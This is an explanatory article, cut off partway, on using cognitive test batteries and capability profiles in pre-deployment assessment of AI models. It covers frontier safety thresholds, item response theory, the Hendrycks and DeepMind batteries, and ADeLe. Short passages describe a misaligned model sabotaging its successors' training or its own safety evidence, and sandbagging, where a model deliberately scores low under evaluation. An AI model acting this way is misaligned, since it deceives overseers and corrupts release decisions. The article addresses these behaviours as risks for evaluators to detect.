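# Cognitive test batteries and capability profiles in pre-deployment assessment of AI models

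## What a cognitive battery measures and what a release decision asks

Companies test what a new AI model can do before they release it. This pre-deployment assessment relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks target one danger, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. A cognitive battery covers a range of mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and planning, with a separate test for each. Some batteries follow the design of human intelligence tests. The result is a capability profile, which lists the model's estimated level on each ability instead of averaging them.

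The company, and sometimes a government, then has to decide whether the model is safe to release, to whom, and with what safeguards. Psychologists did not design intelligence tests for that decision. How much a profile helps depends on what its numbers measure and what the people deciding need to know.

### From a score to a profile

The most common benchmark result is a percentage of correct answers. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that reading ability from this percentage is an inference rather than a direct measurement, and that it rests on a theory evaluators seldom state. For a plain average, that is classical test theory from psychology, which assumes that the observed score equals a true score plus random error, that the errors average out to zero, and that every question is equally informative. One of their examples is MMLU-Pro, a broad test of understanding and reasoning.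 A single question in it may require factual recall, command of language and more than one kind of reasoning, so a rise in a model's total score doesn't show which ability improved.

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale, instead of assuming that all questions count equally. Many adaptive exams for people use it. A question is rated as hard if only the strongest models answer it correctly, and a model is rated as able if it answers hard questions correctly. Software adjusts both sets of estimates together until they fit the right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

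*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) summarises the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. An AI model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds about 73% of the time, two units above about 88%, and one unit below about 27%. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common extension that adds a number for each question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same percentage of correct answers can then receive different ability estimates because they missed different questions.

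A shared, fixed scale also lets evaluators describe tasks in the same units as models. A task's demand level is how much of a given ability it requires. If a task requires level 4 planning and a model is at level 3, an evaluator has some reason, even before running the task, to expect the model to fail.

The method has two weaknesses when the test-takers are AI models. Examiners calibrate human tests on large samples of people, but AI researchers may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can make estimates of item difficulty much less precise. The second weakness, which is harder to fix with more data, is that the method treats errors as random noise. According to Jo and Wilson, the errors of AI models often shift systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings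 and the surrounding context, and most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question. An ability estimate therefore always describes a model's ability under particular test conditions.

Such estimates for several abilities form a profile. A gap is an ability on which the model scores far below its level on other abilities, or below the level that a task or threshold requires. A profile is jagged if the model's scores differ widely between abilities, in a pattern unlike that of humans.

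Whether a gap matters for a given task depends on how the task combines abilities. Jo and Wilson use the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker who cannot subtract will normally get it wrong, however well they add. This is a bottleneck, where the weakest required ability limits performance. Other tasks can be solved in several ways, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. This is called compensation. Statisticians model the extreme form of a bottleneck as an AND gate and the extreme form of compensation as an OR gate. They also allow for slips (failure despite having the skills) and lucky guesses, so a test-taker who lacks a required skill may still pass a given item.

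### What a developer decides, and who decides it

A developer with a finished model has roughly four options. It can release the model to everyone, release it with added safeguards, restrict access to users it trusts, or withhold it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts for misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers can also combine these options. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for filters on general use, with exemptions for trusted users.

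"Release" can mean internal deployment, when a developer's employees use a model for practical work, or external deployment to people and organisations more broadly. OpenAI treats these as separate stages that follow research in sealed-off environments, and it requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Anthropic considers sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) most relevant in the near term inside AI companies, where the model could influence the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety. A test just before public launch comes too late to address this risk of sabotage.

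Company executives usually make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but they need approval from the board and a separate trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks.

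Outside evaluators mostly supply evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the cyber skills of its model Astra before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But much of the testing still takes place within the companies that build the models, according to Kumari's November 2026 press overview, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

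### Thresholds in a few domains

Many developers have written down in advance which findings should change the release decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. They judge these frameworks against a conditional rule. If a measurable indicator of risk reaches a set level, protections must reach a matching level, and if the company cannot achieve that, it pauses development or deployment. In most frameworks, the first condition is a capability threshold, meaning a level of a dangerous capability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards or withholds release.

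OpenAI's framework covers only three domains, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 covers two of the same domains and adds a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

| Domain | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
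|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full making of a biological threat without human intervention | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential; separately, replaces the rare expert whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon |
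| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a high-level goal | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly accounts for a doubled pace of AI progress |

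Each of these entries describes something that a person could do with the model or that the model could do alone, and none mentions reasoning, memory or planning. Applying a capability profile to such a threshold therefore requires a further argument about which abilities the harmful task requires, and at what demand level. The entry closest to a general measure is Anthropic's doubled pace of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, but it concerns a trend across models, not the level of any one model.

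The thresholds may not bind companies firmly. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from established risk management and found a median score of 18%, with scores ranging from 8% to 34%. They criticise subjective words such as "severe" in the thresholds and note that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice.

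The documents also change. Anthropic now recommends its full list of protections for each threshold to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following that list alone. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, which is a reason to test more broadly. A test for a known danger is poorly suited to finding an unknown one, but a battery that covers many abilities might at least show where a new model's abilities have changed unexpectedly. Someone would still have to work out what harm a new strength makes possible.

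### What a pass or a failure establishes

A company cannot stage a real attack to see whether its model would succeed, so it tests the model on substitute tasks. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, having decided in advance which scores count as warning signs. If a model scores below those levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the capability threshold and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can request slower work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies.

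A low result is treated as failure on a rule-out test, which a model would pass if it had the dangerous capability. Clear failure is therefore evidence that the model lacks the capability. A pass proves much less, since the test task is usually easier than causing the harm. Rule-out tests are convenient while models are weak, but once models begin to pass them, the company loses its simplest argument for safety and has to rely on judgement.

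In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI reached a similar point in August, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. It did not report that Astra had reached that level until September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

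A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers brought out its best performance. The prompts, tools, training and computing budget they use to do this are called elicitation. Elicitation includes the harness (OpenAI calls it a "scaffold"), which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. For its threshold tests, OpenAI uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best harnesses available at the time. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later build a better harness.

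Testers sometimes fall short of this standard. In a review of its own practice in October 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Outside evaluators can face worse conditions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also warns that when evaluators can test only the commercial version of a model, its guardrails may hide its full capabilities. These problems raise the chance of a false negative, in which a dangerous capability goes undetected.

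An ordinary cognitive battery measures a model's ability, meaning what it can do, but largely leaves out its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A release decision may depend on either. For example, to argue that a model will not commit sabotage, a developer can offer evidence that the model is unable to do so unnoticed or that it is not inclined to, and Anthropic lists both kinds of evidence. *Machine Psychometrics* proposes test items for inclinations, such as one that checks whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure.

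A model's propensities can also distort a measurement of its ability. A model that performs differently under evaluation than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging, may get a low score that does not reflect what it can do. OpenAI plans to find elicitation methods that overcome this behaviour, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

### Two models with the same average

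A single overall score can hide how a model performs on a particular ability. In an invented example, models A and B take tests of three abilities, each scored from 0 to 10. Only the third ability is dangerous, and the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 5 or higher on it.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average | Reaches 5 on ability 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
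| Model A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Only B crosses the threshold, but the average does not show this. No cut-off on the average can separate the two models, because any cut-off of 6 or below flags both and any higher cut-off clears both.

Giving the third ability more weight would separate A from B but would not solve the underlying problem. If it counts for half of the total and the others for a quarter each, A falls to 5 and B stays at 6. But a third model with scores of 10, 10 and 2 would also get 6, and the developer could not tell it from B by the total. The problem is averaging itself, which lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another whether or not that is possible in the dangerous task.

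The profile keeps the information needed for the decision, but a single good test of ability 3 would provide it with a third of the effort. The other two columns are useful only if they change the developer's conclusion. For example, a real attack might also require abilities 1 and 2, or two scores of 8 might make the 2 look suspicious. When does broad measurement add something to a release decision that a narrow test of the dangerous skill doesn't?

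A's score of 2 is also hard to interpret. It may reflect a true bottleneck that makes the model safe in this respect, a weakness that tools or other strengths can compensate for, or poor testing. A developer that releases A without safeguards is assuming the score reflects a true bottleneck, and needs to know whether it does.

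## Two batteries modelled on human cognition

Two groups of researchers have adapted human intelligence testing to AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led one group, and the other worked at Google DeepMind. Both wanted to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Neither group designed its battery for release decisions, but their profiles have the same form as those of models A and B above, with ten abilities instead of three, and very low scores are difficult to interpret for the same reason.

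### Ten domains from the theory of intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. Its test battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped almost all major individually administered intelligence tests.

The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical technique that researchers use to find test scores that rise and fall together across many people. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, a single underlying ability could explain both results. More than a century of such studies has produced a three-layer hierarchy of abilities. The bottom layer holds dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a set of examples. The middle layer holds broad abilities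 such as reasoning and memory, and general intelligence is at the top. People who do well in one broad ability also tend to do well in the others, as Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. This tendency makes a single IQ score informative about a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each 10% of the total. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

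The battery describes tasks and gives examples rather than fixing a set of questions. A human grader judges whether a model can do the tasks, using the best datasets available at the time. Success on a dataset is usually necessary for credit but not sufficient. One reasoning task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. To test long-term memory storage, the grader might ask what the previous day's conversation was about.

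The current version of the paper gives these scores, with a maximum of 10 points per domain:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | State the main goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
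| Working memory | Keep a list of digits up to date through several changes | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
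| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and ten of them came from the visual and auditory domains. GPT-4 scored zero in both because it could not process images or sound. It also scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, even though it could read those problems.

The scores within each domain are just as uneven. GPT-5 earned full marks in all five branches of mathematics. In reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction and planning, half marks for induction and none for the adaptation task with hidden rules. It could interpret many images but scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes. Both models retrieved ideas fluently but scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident inventions). In long-term memory storage, both failed all three groups of tests: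 linking new information, remembering the gist of a story, and repeating something word for word.

These figures are old for this field. Hendrycks and colleagues published the paper in October 2025, and their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 19 August 2026. Readers therefore can't apply the profile to GPT-6 Astra or any other model whose release developers debated in 2026. The researchers also ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode rather than in the most capable settings, which OpenAI uses for its threshold tests.

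### Workarounds for a missing ability

A model that scores zero on long-term memory can still do tasks that seem to require it by compensating in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and describe two.

In the first, users make up for the model's lack of lasting memory by putting everything relevant, such as a program's whole code, in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The battery treats this window as working memory. The approach takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and the authors expect it to fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

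The second workaround is a search tool, which finds documents and adds them to the model's input. This reduces the errors a model makes when it relies on facts learned in training. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it also hides the fact that the model can't reliably retrieve what it already knows and has no growing record of its own experiences. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

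That warning is sound for forecasting AGI, but a release assessor has to consider attackers, who don't care whether a model remembers last week's work in its weights or in a file of notes. If a model helps with a break-in that lasts an afternoon, the whole operation may fit in its context window, and then its zero for storage doesn't matter. If the operation lasts a month, the lack of storage may slow the model down considerably, provided that Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the limits of long contexts. Assessors can only find out whether the gap is a bottleneck in a particular harmful task by testing the model with the workaround in place.

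### What happens to the average when one score is zero

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but their total score is an ordinary average, so a high score in mathematics can offset a lack of memory. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total because, in their view, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limits it.

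Fourati wants to repair the total itself. He replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent $p$. For $n$ scores between 0 and 1, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, high scores compensate less for low ones. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of all $n$ scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For two scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3 and the harmonic mean 0.18.

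Fourati used an earlier set of GPT-5 scores, which totalled 58%. The right-hand column below shows the results of applying his formula to the current scores.

| Exponent | Fourati's result for GPT-5 | Result with the current scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 49% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 16% | 15% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |

A reader can check the second row by hand. The ten current scores range from 1 for mathematics to 0 for storage. Their square roots average about 0.70, and the square of 0.70 is 0.49.

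Fourati avoids choosing one exponent by averaging the result over all exponents from −1 to 1 (the area under the curve divided by its width). This gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%. With the current scores, GPT-5 would get about 23%.

A score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. This floor largely determines the geometric mean, although he describes it as too small to affect the scores. With a floor of one thousandth, GPT-5's result would be 31% instead of 16%, and with one billionth it would be 8%, even though no memory test can distinguish between these floors.

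The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 60% on auditory processing because it transcribes speech well and speaks fairly naturally. But Fourati's own appendix shows that a geometric mean over the five auditory sub-tests is close to zero, because the model failed the tests of speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with two hard reasoning benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These figures are closer to his measure's scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4 than to the ordinary averages. But percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance, and he makes only three comparisons.

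Fourati's argument about the sensitivity of the measure is stronger. He simulates a GPT-5 whose storage score rises from 0% to 30% while its other scores stay the same. On the current scores, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. If memory is a bottleneck, a modest improvement in it could let the model do much of what its other abilities already allow, yet the ordinary average would barely change. An assessor who relied on the memory gap for safety would want to know about that improvement.

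As a safety measure, however, the stricter total can understate risk, because it gives a low score to a model with uneven abilities. A model that programs superbly but cannot hear would score badly, although breaking into a computer system requires no hearing. The exponent reflects an assumption about how abilities combine, and no single assumption fits every task. An assessor could apply the formula only to the abilities that a given harmful task requires, and estimate the exponent from results on similar tasks. A 2026 Cambridge study takes a related approach to jobs, using a formula called a soft minimum.

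### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework, dated 16 March 2026, has ten faculties, and eight of these are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
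- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but the authors recommend measuring it across all the faculties. They present the list as a hypothesis. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do.

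The evaluation has three stages. In the first, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, because quirks of a format can raise or lower a score. They should also be private, so developers cannot train on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The authors propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. In the third stage, evaluators calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. The authors suggest that item response theory may produce better scores than simple averages, and they want every estimate reported with its uncertainty.

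Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. They evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because its parts are often secret or hard to separate and because people will use the whole system. They admit that this makes a model seem more intelligent when someone builds a better harness around it. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They partly solve this by considering each test individually and giving the human participants the same tools.

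They also don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, since this division describes the human brain and may not apply to AI systems. Instead, they consider how much the system retains, how accurately, and for how long. A model with a built-in file of notes could therefore score zero for long-term storage in one battery and do well on memory in the other. Both results would be correct, because the first battery assesses a component of the model while the second assesses the performance a user would get.

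The paper's authors say that policymakers struggle to write effective rules without measurement, and they hope that profiles will help. For deployment decisions, they point to tests of the complete system on the work it will do, which cognitive tests cannot replace. They see cognitive tests as useful mainly for explaining failures and guiding improvements. They also consider propensities, such as willingness to take risks, critical to deployment decisions, but leave a full treatment to other work.

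### A contest to write the missing tests

The profiles in the paper describe three invented systems. To profile a real one, researchers would need good tests for every faculty, and the paper reports large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good existing benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) therefore announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

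In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes their entry, Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. Its games are simple, but their conditions change halfway through, so a good player has to change plan. In one game, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm to produce them. A Claude Haiku model spent five in-game days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and kept building after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

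In another game, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which opponents. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but spent many turns rechecking worse ones. By the time it committed to the ideal match, the rules had reversed. An assessor could learn something from this behaviour about how a model handles a failing plan, but it wouldn't be visible in a total score. Five human testers found this second set of games trivial.

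But five testers are not a representative sample of adults, and zxsimon acknowledges further problems. To save money, the software counts the farm game as won once a model changes strategy correctly, on the assumption that it would go on to win. A poor result might come from the prompt or from low effort by the model. zxsimon also sees no reason to assume that good play predicts good performance in real work. In zxsimon's view, a test should either closely resemble the real task or give stable results across many prompts and contexts, and Turn Bench does neither.

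Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, reports that a test called GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes. GAUGE checks how accurately a model assesses its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when unsure, and whether the two are connected. The researchers tested eight models from four families on mathematics, logic and factual questions. The result mixes ability with propensity, because a model may correctly assess its confidence as low and answer anyway. A developer deciding whether to let a model act without supervision may care more about this propensity than about how accurately the model assesses its confidence.

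These entries are separate tests, and a profile would require comparable results on all ten faculties from both a single model and a proper human sample. Google DeepMind's next public benchmark, announced on 24 November in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), instead uses 544 prompts to test how reliable language models are.

### Whether human tests are valid for machines

A test is valid for a given purpose if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A psychologist can infer a lot from a short memory test because decades of research have linked such tests to other things people do. That research was on people, and three problems arise when an AI model takes the test.

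**Contamination.** Models learn from text that may include test questions and their answers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies sometimes train on material very close to a test in order to raise their scores. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones, which should expose a model that has memorised answers. These changes are less effective at exposing a model that has learned a strategy for one type of puzzle, and human intelligence tests contain many puzzles of the same few types. The private tasks that Burnell and colleagues propose offer better protection, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds and audits them.

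Contamination mostly raises scores. If an assessor uses a test to rule out a danger, an inflated score causes a false alarm, which is less harmful than clearing a dangerous model. Errors that lower a score, such as an awkward format or a weak prompt, could lead the assessor to clear one.

A small set of tasks can make an average ability look like a strength or a gap. A model that could solve half of all possible tasks of some type has about a one in six chance of solving at least seven out of ten, but less than a one in 20,000 chance of solving at least 70 out of 100. AI models can also give very different answers to the same task on different attempts, which adds noise. In the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, many sub-tests are worth only one or two points, and the grader decides whether to award them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different graders may reach different totals.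 A difference of one point, like that between the earlier and the current total for GPT-5, is too small to mean anything.

The same score can mean different things for a person and a model, even on a test with thousands of fresh questions. Researchers used factor analysis to find which abilities go together in people, but the same abilities may not go together in a language model. A person who solves difficult calculus problems can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation, whereas GPT-5 earned full marks for calculus and none for that kind of memory. Short tests are so useful for people because performance on one test can be used to infer neighbouring abilities. That inference is unsafe for models until someone has checked it on models.

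Models may also solve an item differently from people. They receive text in chunks called tokens and don't see letters as a reader does, which helps to explain why GPT-4 failed simple questions about the letters in a word while writing good paragraphs. In GPT-4 this pattern mainly reflects the format of the input, whereas in a person it might lead a psychologist to suspect a reading disorder.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard the breadth of their battery as its main defence. They test narrow abilities separately, so they don't need to assume that a model that is good at mathematics also has a good memory. The battery describes tasks instead of fixing a dataset, so evaluators can replace a question that turns out to have a shortcut. They also cite two studies that found AI capabilities to be strongly correlated with the computing power used in training, which suggests that some abilities do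 rise together in models. However, the cause is different from the one in humans, and a correlation with scale is little help in predicting a particular gap in a particular model.

Burnell and colleagues answer that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, however it does so. If a system understands a document as well as most adults do, it doesn't matter for this purpose that it reads tokens. They call the framework a starting point. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines and some machine abilities to have no human counterpart. They concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks.

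The second reply is more useful for release decisions. An assessor can use a planning score that predicts which dangerous tasks a model will complete, whether or not the model plans as humans do. Evaluators can check for this link by testing many models on both planning and the dangerous tasks. ADeLe, a method that predicts success from the demands of a task, is one attempt to establish such a link. Until the link is established for a given danger, a low score on a human-style test is a reason to investigate but can't rule out that danger.

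### What an assessor could take from each battery

The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues is ready to use, since anyone can grade a model against its task descriptions. A developer could run it on a new model and its predecessor and look for abilities that have improved sharply. A first score above zero for long-term storage, for example, would be a reason to repeat older tests of long operations, because the earlier results may have depended on the lack of such storage. The profile can also improve elicitation. If a model retains nothing between sessions, the team that tests it for cyberattacks should give it a place to keep notes before concluding that it can't carry out a long attack.

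The framework from Burnell and colleagues would add a proper comparison with people and cover attention, metacognition and social cognition more fully. Metacognition affects whether a model notices its own mistakes when it works alone. Social cognition might be relevant to manipulation, although testing whether a model understands people does not show whether it would deceive them. To use the framework now, an assessor would first have to find or build good enough tests.

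Both scales stop too low to measure expert ability. The scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues ends at a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so GPT-5 would still score 10 out of 10 in mathematics if it could also do original research. The human sample in the DeepMind protocol would contain very few virologists or professional hackers, so a model at the 99th percentile of the general population might be much worse or much better than they are. Developers' thresholds often concern this range, as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons does.

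Neither battery tests directly for a dangerous skill. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They list both separately from AGI and note that such systems may arrive first. A model could therefore cross a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks while its AGI score is still far below 100%.

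## ADeLe: predicting success from the demands of a task

A capability profile helps a release assessor only if it predicts what the model will do on tasks outside the test. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making such predictions, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The preprint appeared in March 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. Evaluators rate the demands of each test question on a set of scales, estimate the model's abilities on the same scales, and compare the two to predict whether the model will succeed on a question it has never attempted.

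### Rating what a question requires

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, one for each scale. Eleven concern general abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five concern knowledge, such as knowledge of the natural sciences or everyday life. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, describe factors that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unfamiliar the question is, and volume is how much work it involves. A separate number from 0 to 100, unguessability, measures how hard it is to get the answer by luck.

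Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three sample questions per level. The researchers tied the levels to the human population so that level 3 in one ability is comparable with level 3 in another. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education.

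Rating thousands of questions by hand on 18 scales would take too long, so the researchers used GPT-4o. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three raters for each question, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. The researchers measured agreement with an index that is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for random ones. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

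The full battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which appeared at AI conferences in 2024. The researchers left out benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 already scored above 75%, and tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones. They also removed questions whose answers two AI graders could not agree on. The remaining text questions have short, checkable answers and are very different from long tasks such as a weeks-long cyberattack.

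### Reading an ability off a curve

The evaluator runs the model on the whole battery and then examines one scale at a time. To test logical reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluator keeps only questions that require exactly level 3 on that scale and at most level 3 on every other. Otherwise, the model could fail a question because it also required graduate chemistry, which would make the model's logical reasoning look worse than it is.

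Suppose an invented model gets these results on one scale:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 85% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Fitted curve | 95% | 84% | 60% | 29% | 10% |

The ability score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Success falls from 60% to 30% between levels 3 and 4, and 50% is a third of the way down, so the model's ability is about 3.3. The researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve instead of drawing a straight line between two points. Here that curve is

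$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.29(d - 3.3)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand level and $p$ the chance of success. In practice they report the area under the curve, which is also about 3.3 in this example.

An ability of 3.3 is not a hard limit, because the model fails two in five questions at level 3 and solves one in ten at level 5.

Unlike a percentage score, a model's ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator copied the hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would remain 4.3. The ability estimate also uses only the model's own answers, whereas estimates from item response theory change when the set of models changes.

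The curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery, as Zhou and colleagues concede in the paper's supplement. If hard logic questions usually require a lot of mathematical knowledge as well, a weakness in mathematics can lower the logic score. Their description of the measurements as independent of other tasks and models is therefore slightly too strong.

### The profiles of fifteen models

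The researchers profiled six OpenAI models (from Babbage-002 to o1), five Llama models, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

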